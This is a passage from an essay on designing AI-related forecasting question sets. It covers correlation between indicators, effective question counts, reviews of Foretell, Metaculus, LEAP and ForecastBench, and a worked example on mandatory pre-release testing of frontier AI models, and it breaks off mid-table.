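*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for another lottery, in which each question may depend strongly on a limited block of others. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the block size, so blocks of five need 25 times as many as single questions. The guarantee covers the worst case and is very loose. To choose between two forecasters to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, it requires about 23 million questions even if every block is a single question. It also requires that everything outside a question's block move that question's probability by less than a twentieth of the 0.01 margin, or 0.05 percentage points. A chip shortage would move the probabilities of most AI questions by much more than that, so the whole set would become one block.

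### When a second indicator adds little

A decision-maker who combines several forecasts needs to know whether they rest on the same information. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock imagines a president whose advisers each see a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they all rely on the same information, the president's estimate should stay close to 70%. If one relies on satellite images, another on informants and a third on code breaking, it should be higher. Starting from even odds, three independent pieces of evidence that would each justify 70% alone would together justify about 93%.

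Indicators can duplicate each other in the same way. Suppose the employment ministry wants to predict how many programmers' jobs AI will have replaced by 2035, and is considering three indicators:

- A, the top score on a test of real software work, has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome.
- B, the top score on a rival test, has a correlation of 0.45.
- C, the share of companies that use AI-written code without a person checking it, has a correlation of 0.3.

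The square of each correlation is the share of variance that the indicator explains, so A explains 25%, B about 20% and C 9%. If the ministry could afford two questions and chose them by these figures, it would take A and B. But the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while C has a correlation of only 0.15 with A. After A, the extra variance that B explains is

(r_B − r_A × r_AB)² ÷ (1 − r_AB²),

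where r_A and r_B are the correlations of A and B with the outcome, and r_AB is their correlation with each other.

| Indicators | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| A | 25.0% |
| A and B | 25.7% |
| A and C | 30.2% |

B adds 0.7 points and C adds 5.2. B has a 0.8 correlation with A, and A has a 0.5 correlation with the outcome. A alone therefore accounts for 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) of B's 0.45 correlation with the outcome, and only the remaining 0.05 is new. C is less correlated with the outcome than B is, but most of its correlation comes from something that A doesn't measure.

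A designer should therefore choose the most informative indicator first, then whichever adds most to the ones already chosen. The VOI of each question on its own isn't enough for this. The designer also needs to know how the indicators depend on each other, and can estimate this by asking forecasters for the probability that two of them both happen. If A′ and B′ are yes-or-no versions of the two tests, with probabilities of 30% and 40%, independence would imply a 12% chance of two yeses. A forecaster who says 20% is implying a correlation of

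(0.20 − 0.12) ÷ √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.36.

This takes one more answer for each pair, and ten indicators have 45 pairs, so it is only practical for a shortlist. A quicker method is to check whether the same forecasters give high answers to both questions, but this measures how people's opinions correlate. Optimists may give high answers on both chip sales and AI safety even if neither depends on the other.

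### How many unrelated indicators one outcome can have

Designers would like every indicator to be strongly related to the outcome and unrelated to the others. But two indicators with very strong links to an outcome must be correlated with each other, as the first section showed. The limit is tighter for larger sets, since at most 1/r² mutually uncorrelated indicators can each have a correlation of r with the same outcome.

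To prove it, put the outcome Y and the indicators X₁ to X_k on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each indicator has a correlation of r with Y, and none with the other indicators. Now subtract r(X₁ + … + X_k) from Y. The variance of what remains is

1 − 2kr² + kr² = 1 − kr².

A variance can't be negative, so k can't exceed 1/r².

An outcome can have at most 11 indicators that are uncorrelated with each other if each has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, four if each correlation is 0.5, and two if it is 0.7. A designer who claims to have ten unrelated indicators, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, must have misjudged something, because the average correlation between those indicators would have to be at least 0.17.

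When indicators do depend on each other, the formula for the effective number applies again. If k indicators each have a correlation of r with the outcome and c with each other, together they explain

r² × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)

of its variance. Ten indicators with r at 0.4 explain 84% if c is 0.1, but only 29% if c is 0.5. In the second case, the first three already explain 24%, so the other seven contribute 5 points between them.

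### Effects of a trend and separate causes

Whether correlation between indicators is a problem depends on its cause. Suppose first that the outcome is itself a trend, such as the general ability of AI systems, and the indicators are its effects. Each test score reflects the trend plus some luck or peculiarity specific to that test. If every score has a correlation of 0.5 with the trend, and the test-specific parts are unrelated, any two scores have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. Four scores together explain 57% of the variance in the trend, and ten explain 77%. The scores correlate because they measure the same thing, and adding more of them keeps improving the estimate.

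Most decision-makers care about outcomes that the trend in AI ability only partly determines, such as job losses or cyberattacks. Suppose the trend has a correlation of 0.6 with job losses, and each test score has a correlation of 0.8 with the trend. One test then explains 23% of the variance in job losses, two explain 28% and ten explain 34%. No number of tests can explain more than 36%, because that is all the trend explains. An indicator of a separate cause, such as a change in employment law, would add 9 points if it had a correlation of 0.3 with job losses and none with the trend. That is more than the second test adds (5 points) and almost as much as the last nine tests add together (11 points).

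Causes can be unrelated to each other and still explain an outcome completely, as four uncorrelated causes would if each had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. But causes often matter only in combination, and their individual correlations with the outcome understate this joint effect. Suppose an attack on a hospital network happens exactly when three conditions hold: AI agents are able to break in, criminals have access to those agents, and hospitals haven't repaired their systems. If each condition is 50% likely and they are independent, the chance of an attack is 12.5%. Each condition on its own explains about 14% of the variance in the outcome, and the three together add up to about 43%. Yet someone who knew whether each condition held would know whether an attack would happen. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about combinations of answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did for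 their four leading questions.

### The 2015 cluster

These limits apply to the cluster of questions on a "fourth industrial revolution" from the first section. The outcome was rapid progress in AI that causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. Karger and colleagues show three early signs from the cluster, which experts nominated in 2015. The experts were told to look for signs that correlated strongly with the outcome but weakly with each other.

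If three signs are uncorrelated with one another, they can each have a correlation of at most 0.58 with the outcome, and at that level they would together predict it perfectly. Nobody could have expected three questions about the next few years to do that, so the true correlations with the outcome must have been weaker, or the signs related, or both. The experts had no data to calculate how strongly the signs were correlated with one another or with the outcome. Karger and colleagues say such clusters rest on informed observers' hunches, and admit that they have no objective way to check how well those observers choose.

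The instruction to choose unrelated signs also discourages some useful ones. If two signs are both effects of the coming disruption, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with it, they should have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. An expert who insists on unrelated signs would reject one of them because of that correlation, even though both help predict the disruption. It would be better to ask the experts whether one sign would still help them predict the other if they already knew that the disruption was coming. If not, the two signs provide separate evidence. If so, that suggests the signs share something else, such as dependence on one company's plans, and the designer should probably drop one.

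Karger and colleagues argue that a cluster of indicators is less noisy than a single one, and so easier to predict. This is true when the indicators measure the same trend, because their separate errors partly cancel. The argument is weaker when they have different causes. AlphaGo's victory was a sign of what AI could do, while the automation of accounting jobs also depended on employers, clients and regulators. Averaging a yes for the first with a no for the second would suggest a partial revolution, and would hide the more useful finding that AI had become much more capable without the loss of jobs.

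Levi's objection to Tetlock's question about China, that the parts may not add up, is strongest in cases like this. When someone in the 2015 class asked how to weigh the parts, Tetlock suggested asking how likely each event would be under each of two rival views, and using the ratio. Multiplying those ratios can mislead if the events aren't independent under each view. Suppose two events are each 80% likely on one view and 20% likely on the other. If they are independent under both views, two yeses favour the first view by 16 to 1. But if they nearly always happen together, so that the chance of both is 76% on the first view and 18% on the second, the ratio is only about 4 to 1. Asking each camp for the probability that both events happen avoids this mistake.

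### Spreading the questions out

An organiser can limit the effect of correlation by grouping questions before the tournament according to what drives them, which might be the next generation of models, legislation or chip supply. In the simplest case that Frongillo and colleagues consider, all the questions in a block always resolve the same way, so each block counts as one event. Questions in real groups are less strongly correlated. Forty questions in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, have an effective number of 18. If all 40 had that correlation with each other, the effective number would be 3.

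However, even a correlation of 0.05 between questions in different groups cuts the effective number of questions from 18 to 10. Frongillo and colleagues give the similar example of American elections, where local issues affect races in one state and national issues shift every race slightly. In AI, investment may likewise shift the outcome of every question slightly. Replacing some questions with ones that investment barely affects would raise the effective number, but those questions may be less relevant to the decision.

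Weighting matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose a set contains 30 benchmark questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and ten independent questions on other subjects. If every question gets equal weight, the effective number of questions is 3.4. Dropping all 30 benchmark questions would raise it to 10. Keeping them but counting their average as a single question raises it to 11.5, close to the 11.9 that the best possible weights would give. The organiser can get most of this benefit without knowing the exact correlations. However, forecasters may put little effort into questions that hardly affect their score, and someone has to defend the choice of groups. Announcing the weights in advance makes it harder to choose them to favour a particular forecaster.

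The organiser should use the same groups to report the results. With eight groups, the organiser can calculate each forecaster's average score in each group, then test whether the eight differences between two forecasters consistently favour one of them. Treating these differences as eight observations reflects how little evidence there is, but it raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.4. A large surprise that affects several groups can still make the results misleading. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, this approach would have put the four AI tests in one group.

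Staggering the dates on which questions resolve can keep one surprise from affecting all of them, but only if forecasters also make their forecasts at different times. If they answer questions about both June and December in January, a breakthrough in March would upset both sets of forecasts. If they answer the December questions in July instead, they already know about the breakthrough, and their errors come mostly from later events. For tests of AI models on past events, Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that an event such as the 2024 US presidential election affects only one of them. Staggering is slow, however. Three six-month rounds take a year and a half, and testing forecasts with long horizons takes much longer.

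Conditional questions can also separate a shared cause from its consequences. McCaslin and colleagues call their conditional trees simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. The ministry could ask whether AI will pass its trial of software work by 2028, and then ask what will happen to programmers' pay, hiring and training if it does. Forecasters can answer the later questions without guessing the trial's result, so someone who gets the trial wrong isn't penalized four times for the same mistake.

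Conditional questions waste forecasts when their condition isn't met. If the trial has a 20% chance of success, the organiser will annul questions conditional on its success 80% of the time, so getting 320 scored answers would take about 1,600 such questions. Asking about both results of the trial avoids some of this waste but doubles the work for forecasters. Conditional questions are therefore better suited to informing a decision than to ranking forecasters.

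### Treating a group as one measurement

When a group of indicators reflects a single hidden trend, a designer can use them together to estimate that trend instead of treating them as separate evidence. The designer models each indicator as the trend multiplied by some factor, plus its own error. If four test scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the trend, they have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and their average captures 88% of the trend's variance. The average of ten such scores would capture 95%. A set with room for ten questions could therefore include four tests and use the other six places for questions about different causes.

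Epoch AI's index of model capabilities offers a practical way to apply this idea. A question set could include one forecast of the index for a given date, followed by questions about jobs, accidents or laws that are conditional on a high or a low value. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress would then appear only in the index forecast, and the other questions would show whether forecasters also disagree about the effects of fast progress.

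The approach depends heavily on the indicators still measuring the same thing. If developers start training models for half the tests, those scores will rise faster than the others, and the average will exaggerate the trend. Designers should publish the separate scores beside the average and decide in advance how large a gap between scores would make them stop treating the group as one measurement.

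## What earlier question sets chose and what they gave up

Designers of past AI question sets also had to balance relevance, resolvability and independence, and their choices depended on what they wanted to learn. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts which questions about AI forecasting most needed research. Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collected forecasts for US policymakers. Metaculus held a public tournament on AI progress, and FRI surveys experts every month through LEAP. FutureSearch generated its 1,499 questions to measure how well AI models forecast, and FRI runs the ForecastBench benchmark for the same purpose.

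| Set | Purpose | Size | Horizon | Who picked the questions | Treatment of dependence | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2020 | Setting research priorities | Nearly 40 research questions | None | 15 experts | Merging duplicates and grouping by topic | Resolvability |
| Foretell and its successors, from 2020 | Informing US policy | 409 questions in the final archive | 3 to 18 months at Foretell | Analysts, later at policymakers' request | Averaging related questions | A tested link between the questions and the larger issue |
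| Metaculus AI tournament, 2020–2023 | Mapping AI progress | 111 questions | 6 months to over 6 years | Metaculus, for a charitable funder | Several categories and a range of dates | Prizes for accuracy on the most distant questions |
| LEAP, from 2025 | Informing policymakers | 5 or 6 questions a month | End of 2025 to 2040 | FRI, with ideas from advisers and panelists | Varied topics | Independence |
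| FutureSearch, 2025 | Measuring AI forecasters | 1,499 questions | Up to three months | AI agents | Removing near-duplicates | Relevance to particular decisions |
| ForecastBench | Measuring AI forecasters | Still growing | One week to 10 years | FRI, from data series and forecasting platforms | Equal weight for two types of question | Relevance, for questions about data series |

### The 2020 Delphi study

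In a Delphi study, organisers ask experts for their views, show them a summary of everyone's answers and then ask again. For theirs, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts, mostly from economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. The experts suggested questions and methods in their own words. The organisers merged overlapping suggestions, and 12 of the experts then rated each remaining suggestion from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

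The experts rated the question of how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers 4.54 for importance and 3.34 for feasibility. They rated the question of how to combine and report metrics 4.09 for importance and 4.31 for feasibility. If you added the two ratings, the metrics question would rank higher, at 8.40 to 7.88, because it is easier to answer, even though the experts rated it less important. A designer who wants a relevant set should therefore remove unimportant questions first, then compare the rest on feasibility.

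Small differences in these ratings mean little, because only seven to eleven people rated most questions. With eight raters and a typical standard deviation of one point, an average has a standard error of about 0.35. The 0.45-point gap in importance between those two questions could easily be due to chance, but the gap of nearly one point in feasibility probably isn't.

The experts also rated the importance of different methods. "Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets" scored 4.29, the second-highest of any method, and forecasting tournaments scored 2.99, the third-lowest. The experts apparently thought choosing what to forecast mattered more than running tournaments.

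The study produced a published research agenda, but none of its questions had resolution rules, so there were no forecasts to score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the same procedure could produce resolvable questions about AI, but conceded that decision-makers might not find them useful. They suggested showing policy professionals and executives some past forecasting questions and asking which would have helped. A designer can do this in an afternoon with twenty old questions and no new forecasts.

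### Foretell and its successors

Foretell's designers started with the larger issue and worked down to questions that would resolve. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025:

- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions between the US and China fall and the AI industry booms.
- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry still booms.
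- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the industry declines, so it relies more on defence funding.

Each scenario calls for different policies on matters such as export controls and immigration. CSET broke the scenarios into "predictors", such as rising US–China tensions, and chose measurable quantities, or metrics, for each. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* recommends using several metrics per predictor because no single metric captures a predictor fully. About 1,000 people had registered to forecast, most of them graduate students in relevant fields.

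CSET then compared the crowd's forecast of each metric with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 toward less trade. The other three metrics for rising tensions, with their departures, were fewer visas for Chinese citizens of exceptional ability (1.1), worse public opinion of China (0.5) and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The four departures averaged 0.6.

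Averaging stops four related metrics from counting as four separate reasons to expect a scenario, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shared cause. The COVID-19 pandemic probably reduced both trade and visas in 2020, so part of the apparent rise in tensions may have had little to do with relations between the two governments.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They did not average the predictors into a score for each scenario, because they had too few predictors and the errors would have grown. The published figures show how serious this problem was. If you counted each departure as positive when it points towards a scenario and negative when it points away, Virtually Integrated, the scenario they considered least likely, would have the highest average, at 0.9. Tense Economic-Security Balance would average 0.3 and Domestic &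 Securitized −0.9.

This reversal comes from one metric, remote jobs for software engineers, which had a departure of 5.2. Virtually Integrated was the only scenario that included growth in remote technology work, and without that metric it would score −0.2 and come last. CSET's questions had clear answers and a plausible diagram connected them to policy, but the method had no step for estimating how much each metric should change the probability of a scenario. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters to make that estimate in their conditional trees.

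CSET later analysed the 16 metric questions that had resolved. Its early results suggested that crowds might be able to predict departures from a trend, which is encouraging for forecasts of the metrics, although the sample is small. The analysis didn't test whether the metrics predicted the scenarios.

In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions. According to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran INFER with the forecasting company Cultivate Labs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes INFER's more detailed version of the same method. Staff divided a strategic issue into drivers, and large drivers into sub-drivers. They then looked for signals, which are events or measurements that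 show how a driver is changing, and turned them into forecasting questions.

One of these issues was whether the US would keep its competitive advantage in AI. INFER took the contributing factors, such as national strategy, from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Using an official report saves time and gives policymakers categories they already know. But if the commission missed a cause of American success or failure, questions based on its report probably won't cover it either.

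After collecting forecasts, staff combined them into a dashboard, report or index, with advice from managers, analysts and subject specialists. The weakest step in Foretell's method, working out how the forecasts fitted together, still depended on these people's judgment.

The research organisation RAND took over the programme in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By then the questions began with requests from RAND researchers and the policymakers they supported, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Staff worked out what the requester wanted to know, then broke it into smaller questions. Starting from a request better ensures relevance than starting from a scenario written by the forecasting team, because somebody has already said they want the answer.

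RAND relaunched the site in September 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) says the programme aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on critical US policy questions. The programme has since ended, and its read-only archive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative site, lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 received scores. Some of the other 111 may still have been open when the programme closed. A designer who plans questions lasting several years should therefore decide who will resolve them if the host organisation loses interest or funding.

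After the programme ended, RAND and Metaculus published a new version of the method, which *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) describes as exploratory. They filter candidate questions by value of information before anyone forecasts them, and they revisit the scenarios when a question resolves in a surprising way. The filter fills part of the gap in Foretell's method because it requires someone to estimate how much each answer would matter.

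### Metaculus's AI tournament

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. It also ran the questions on Hypermind, another forecasting site. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counts 111 questions on Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously.

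The tournament ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with a prize pool of $50,000. Its organisers wanted a large collection of forecasts over different periods. They planned to train models to combine these forecasts and then build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI", according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*. They needed distant questions as well as near ones, since forecasts covering only the next year would be of little use to a funder planning for the next decade.

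Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) explains that every round included questions that would resolve only after the organisers had judged the tournament and paid the prizes. Most of these were about events more than two years away. The prizes could not reward accuracy on them, so contestants who cared mainly about money had little reason to research the questions that mattered most to the map. Organisers could now use reciprocal scoring, which rewards contestants for predicting other people's forecasts, although this has problems too.

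The rounds were also too small to rank forecasters reliably. Metaculus' *Contests* page lists 30 questions for the Deep Learning Round, which ran for two months in early 2021. Detecting an average error of 10 percentage points takes about 320 independent questions, and questions about deep learning are far from independent. With only 30, organizers could identify a very poor forecaster but couldn't reliably tell which of two good ones was better.

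The same problem makes it hard to learn from the crowd's mistakes. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. If the errors on those questions had an average correlation of 0.1, the 64 questions would provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. With so few, an analyst could miss a substantial bias or mistake a single surprise for a bias.

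Some of Metaculus's question writers later judged many of their own AI questions to be flawed, and tried to do better in the 76-question database described earlier. *Long list of AI questions*, a separate collection, includes questions that a tournament would have to leave out. It sorts the most important questions into groups, including those suitable for a tournament and those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. The boundary between these two groups is "fairly arbitrary", because Metaculus has stricter standards than Manifold. A list of the rejected questions shows what is lost by using the tournament format, and lets people try a council or reciprocal scoring on the best of them.

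Since the tournament closed, Metaculus has used other tournaments to compare AI forecasters with professional ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals outscored a team of the best AI forecasters in all four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, by a statistically significant margin in three of them. These results show how well models from 2024 and 2025 could forecast, whereas the original tournament was about where AI is heading.

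### LEAP

FRI designed LEAP to inform policymakers, which affected its choice of experts as well as questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI invited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely changed FRI's main results.

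Each monthly survey contains five or six questions, and FRI expects experts to finish it in 30 to 40 minutes. Experts receive about $167 per survey. If all 339 took part, each question would cost roughly $10,000 in expert fees.

FRI takes question ideas from research papers, policy reports, forecasting platforms, public statements by AI leaders, its academic advisers and its panelists. The five categories of questions are capabilities, adoption, effects on society, broad scenarios, and inputs such as investment. This range suits policymakers with different responsibilities. However, FRI doesn't design the set around one decision, so an official choosing between two safeguards may find no question whose answer would change the choice.

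#### Two dates for one question

Some LEAP questions resolved as early as the end of 2025, and many require forecasts for both 2030 and 2040. FRI plans to test whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the long run. It will also repeat earlier questions from the second year onward to track how people change their minds.

Asking the same question for two dates saves experts from reading two sets of rules, but the two forecasts aren't independent evidence. For example, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. If the 2030 figure turned out to be 15%, the 2040 forecast would almost certainly be too low as well. A scorer should put both dates in the same group.

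Fast progress can also make a question uninformative long before its final date. In mid-2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, so asking the question again would mostly test whether panelists knew about recent results. FRI intended the question to cover more than five years, but it stopped being informative in less than two.

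#### Clean data and lost meaning

To make questions resolvable, FRI often uses a published data series. For one question, forecasters predicted the figure that the website Our World in Data will report for global private investment in AI. The figure for 2024 was $130 billion, and the median expert expected $260 billion by 2030. But the series covers only certain private deals, and may leave out much of listed companies' spending, internal research budgets and data centre construction. A government planning its electricity supply cares about data centres, and could be badly misled if it treated this figure as total investment in AI.

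A published figure can also change after people have used it. When FRI asked experts what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told them the current share was about 2%. Their median forecast was 18%, or nine times that share. The research behind the 2% figure was later revised and now implies about 4.1%, which makes the same forecast only about 4.4 times the current share. The experts might have answered differently had they seen the new figure. A designer should save the version of the data that forecasters saw and ask them again after a large revision.

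FRI worded its questions carefully but still dropped one about the use of AI in school lessons because too many people had misinterpreted it. It kept the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, which it can score, although it doesn't ask people directly how likely each scenario is.

#### Questions from the panelists' own words

FRI also uses open-ended answers to write later questions. In one survey, it asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI. In the next, it asked what percentage of the expert panel would consider each of the most common answers a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

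This takes much less effort than interviewing experts individually, and it can reveal concerns that FRI's staff had not considered. But the most common answer isn't necessarily the most informative. If 100 experts mention poor memory and one mentions a rare weakness that would change everybody's forecast, choosing by count will discard the better idea. FRI could keep a few unusual answers and ask a small group to rate them all by value of information. The final question also resolves by a panel vote, so it has the same drawbacks as the question about scenarios.

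Later surveys can examine a single mechanism in more depth. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed around the possibility that AI will speed up AI research and cause an explosion in capabilities. The survey covered research, company valuations, hiring and the construction of large data centres. These topics are closely linked, which makes the survey less useful for ranking forecasters but can help policymakers, because the answers may show where forecasters expect a chain of events to stop. For example, experts might expect AI to do much more research while hiring continues as before, perhaps because they think companies will still need people to direct the work.

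### Sets for measuring AI forecasters

Designers who want to compare AI forecasters can reverse LEAP's priorities. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as secondary, along with having a range of time horizons. Their primary criteria for each question are that it resolves unambiguously and soon, rewards research and judgment, and has an answer that isn't almost certain in advance. Their primary criteria for the whole set are that it is large, varied, suitably difficult and representative of real forecasting, with outcomes "as uncorrelated as possible".

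Their process began with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts. AI agents wrote up to seven rough questions from each text, and other agents added precise rules, producing 14,073 drafts. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts, all due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The short deadline let the team score the models within months, but the team learned nothing about how well the models forecast several years ahead.

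The software-written questions had an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with 8% on Metaculus, but this does not show that they are more reliable than questions people write for the same dates. The 4% comes from just three annulled questions, and its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be about the same as Metaculus's. Metaculus also has many questions that stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear. The evidence does show that software can write questions that usually resolve.

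#### Different questions with the same cause

Bosse and colleagues checked variety by having a language model compare random pairs of questions within each of 12 topics. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and only 2% as quite similar. This is good evidence that the set contains few repeats, but the answers to some questions still share a cause. For example, unusually warm seas could make a yes more likely on three questions about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: whether it will have at least 15 named storms, whether it will have at least four major hurricanes, and whether the total energy of its storms will pass a threshold.

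A small amount of dependence matters in a set this large. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of 0.02 within each topic and none between topics, the effective number of questions would be about 330 instead of 1,499. At a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 80. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 random resamples that Bosse and colleagues drew from their results. If they resampled individual questions, as is usual, that figure overstates how certain the ranking is. Resampling whole topics would be a stricter test, although there are only 12.

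None of the 12 topics is AI. The largest is regulation and policy, with 337 questions, and 121 questions are about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The results could help a ministry choose an AI model for general forecasting, but they are only indirect evidence of which model to trust on the future of AI. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for later sets.

Researchers also used the set to test whether forecasting subquestions first improves a forecast. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions that it expected to be informative. Forecasting these first improved the average Brier score on the original questions from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may have come from the additional research, or from doing that research two days later. Even so, this is a direct test of the idea behind Foretell's method, because researchers could compare forecasts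 made with and without the subquestions against what happened.

#### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

ForecastBench combines two types of question. "Dataset questions" are about regularly published figures, such as interest rates, share prices and temperatures. "Market questions" come from four public forecasting platforms and cover a wider range of events. FRI averages the scores for each type separately and weights the two averages equally. This keeps dataset questions from dominating the overall score through sheer number, but it also means half the score comes from predicting data series.

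In 2026 Good Judgment objected that this favours AI systems, which do well with plenty of past data and quick feedback. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it benefits if readers doubt the AI scores. It acknowledges that ForecastBench is a serious research project, and readers can check the company's main point against the separate scores.

In April 2026 superforecasters led on both types of question. On market questions they scored 80.3 on FRI's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), and the best AI system scored 75.8. The corresponding Brier scores were about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's was about 50% higher. Newer models may have narrowed or closed this gap. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so FRI adjusted the scores for difficulty.

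Headlines saying that AI had caught up were based on a preliminary ranking that used only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on it in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. That ranking may still be more useful to a company that wants to predict interest rates. Results on the market questions matter more to a foreign ministry, although Good Judgment notes that some of these questions also concern commodity prices or casualty counts.

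Another weakness of market questions is that an AI system can score well by copying the platform's current forecast, which adds no information. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received these forecasts with the questions, it submitted the same number for 26 of 122 questions, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. A designer who takes questions from public platforms should therefore score the market's forecast too, and measure how much each system improves on it.

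## Assembling a set: a worked example

Suppose a government office must decide by December 2027 whether to require independent testing of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones, before developers release them. Its country has no leading developer and depends on foreign models. The office can ask 40 forecasters up to 24 questions. At 20 minutes a question, the full set would take each forecaster eight hours. All of the office's numbers below are illustrative.

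British officials are divided over a similar choice. In December 2026 the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked AI companies to allow testing before release and warned that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). The same month, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for testing because Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

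### The choice and the beliefs behind it

The office can leave testing voluntary or require it. Its target outcome is that the rule would do more good than harm, and officials currently put the probability of that at 40%. They consider the two mistakes equally bad, so they will require testing only if the probability rises above 50%. Someone who thinks wrongly leaving testing voluntary is twice as bad as wrongly requiring it should use a threshold of one third, and would require testing today. The MI6 chief's warning is an argument for the lower threshold. The office should settle the threshold before it chooses questions, because the threshold determines which answers could change the decision.

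The officials then write down what would move them from 40%. They identify four drivers:

- **Harm.** The rule is worth more if released models cause serious damage.
- **Testing.** It is worth more if outside testers find dangers that developers miss.
- **Cooperation.** It is worth less if developers allow outside tests anyway. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
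- **Cost.** It is worth less if it delays useful models or, as Reynolds fears, drives them away.

### Listing and screening candidates

The office gathers 60 candidate questions from interviews, public question lists and a language model. It drops 12 that are unlikely to resolve cleanly. One is "Will a developer release a model that it knows to be dangerous?" Officials would value the answer, but outsiders could rarely establish what the developer knew.

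The office keeps one question that no observation can settle, because the decision depends so directly on the answer: "How much would the rule reduce the chance of a disaster?" The office splits its forecasters into two teams of 20 and uses reciprocal scoring, in which each team predicts the other's median estimate. Forecasters must assume the rule takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. They give the reduction in percentage points, as Karger and colleagues recommend for such policies, because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents far more expected harm than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. The office counts the result as a yes if the combined median is at least two percentage points.

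### Scoring each candidate

Eight raters, chosen from both sides of the argument, spend ten minutes on each of the 48 remaining candidates, which takes each rater a full working day. They estimate the chance of a yes and what they would believe about the rule after either answer. The office averages their estimates and uses the variance measure from the health service example to calculate how much of its uncertainty each question would remove on average. For example, the raters put the chance of an AI-run attack that shuts down a hospital, port or power company at 25%. Such an attack would raise the office's belief from 40% to 64%, and its absence would lower it to 32%. The question would therefore remove 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.64 − 0.32)² ÷ 0.24 = 8% of the uncertainty, where 0.24 is the variance of a 40% forecast.

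The score multiplies this by the chance that the question resolves cleanly and by the share of its information that will be available in time. Questions close on 30 September 2027 unless the table gives another date.

| Candidate | Driver | Chance of yes | Belief after yes / no | Information | Resolves cleanly | Available in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
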